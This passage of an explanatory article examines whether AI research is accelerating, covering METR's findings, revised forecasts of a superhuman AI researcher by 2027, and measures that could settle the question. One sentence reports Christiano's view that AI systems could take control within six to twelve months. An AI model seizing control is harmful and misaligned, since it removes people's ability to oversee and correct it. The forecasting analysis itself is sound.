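Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since *r* could still be above 1.

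The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this difficulty as it did in mathematics. Models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026, and he thinks AI research also lets them practise on problems with checkable answers. An automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much in a week. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for experiments, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing a training method properly may take many chips for weeks.

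### How forecasters responded

METR's report changed many forecasts in November 2026. According to Zvi, who collected the responses, everyone who took part in a new AI Futures Project forecast expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means an AI able to take over all the work of AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, had previously given a median date of about 2030. The group put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

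The project compared METR's finding with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and concluded that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of an acceleration like the recent one at about 4 per cent. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris put the chance that a company would build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

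Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Zvi, he thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months, and he has called for a pause until researchers know much more about making AI safe and secure. If events moved that quickly, the takeoff would probably count as fast by his own definition.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks others now treat this possibility as the expected outcome. He also complains that they should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Some reply that a company's statements about itself deserve less weight than an outside investigation.

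These forecasts should not count as independent confirmation of METR's result. The AI Futures Project named the report as the largest single influence on its new dates, and Greenblatt called it a big update. If METR overestimated the speed-up, so did all the forecasters. The changes do show that the result surprised informed people, including people who already expected AI to transform the world within a decade.

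Some of the forecasts also assume more than METR measured. Rodriguez describes a possible sequence in which Anthropic needs only six months to do what used to take two years, then three months, and eventually six weeks. This requires the speed-up to keep doubling. METR takes the possibility seriously because it saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its final assessment. Finding no bottleneck also doesn't show that progress is already following such a sequence.

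### Observations that would settle the question

The three possible patterns make different predictions about the Epoch index and similar measures.

| Pattern | What the scores would show | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A steady exponential | The same gain every year, before and after 2024 | Epoch's index contradicts it: the slope nearly doubled in 2024 |
| One step to a faster exponential | A steeper line after 2024 that then stays straight | Epoch's index fits this well up to September 2026 |
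| Continuing acceleration | A slope that rises repeatedly, at more than one company | METR found a further rise at Anthropic, from partly secret data |

METR mentions signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen again. Those data would be the most relevant to the last row, but the public can't assess them.

More test scores will be slow to show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose Anthropic's pace, now 1.9 times its old rate of 13.6 points a year, doubled smoothly over the next year. After six months, its models would be only about 2.5 points ahead of where a constant pace would have put them. Nobody could reliably detect that difference, since Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points away from the trend. After a full year the gap would be about 11 points, which should be visible, but by then progress would be nearly four times as fast as it was before October 2025.

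Measuring causes could provide better evidence sooner. If Anthropic published how quickly its R&D compute had grown, outsiders could test Tadepalli's explanation. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would separate the effects of AI and compute more directly, but no AI company has published one. Regular figures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same measure would show whether the speed-up is general or whether Anthropic was catching up. A new set of tasks that take people weeks would let METR follow time horizons past 16 hours, and repeated data on real research would show whether the growth Naam found has stayed slow.

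Ord's analysis implies that even complete data could not establish that growth will reach a singularity. The data could show whether progress sped up again while its other inputs grew at their old rates, as it would with a stronger feedback loop.
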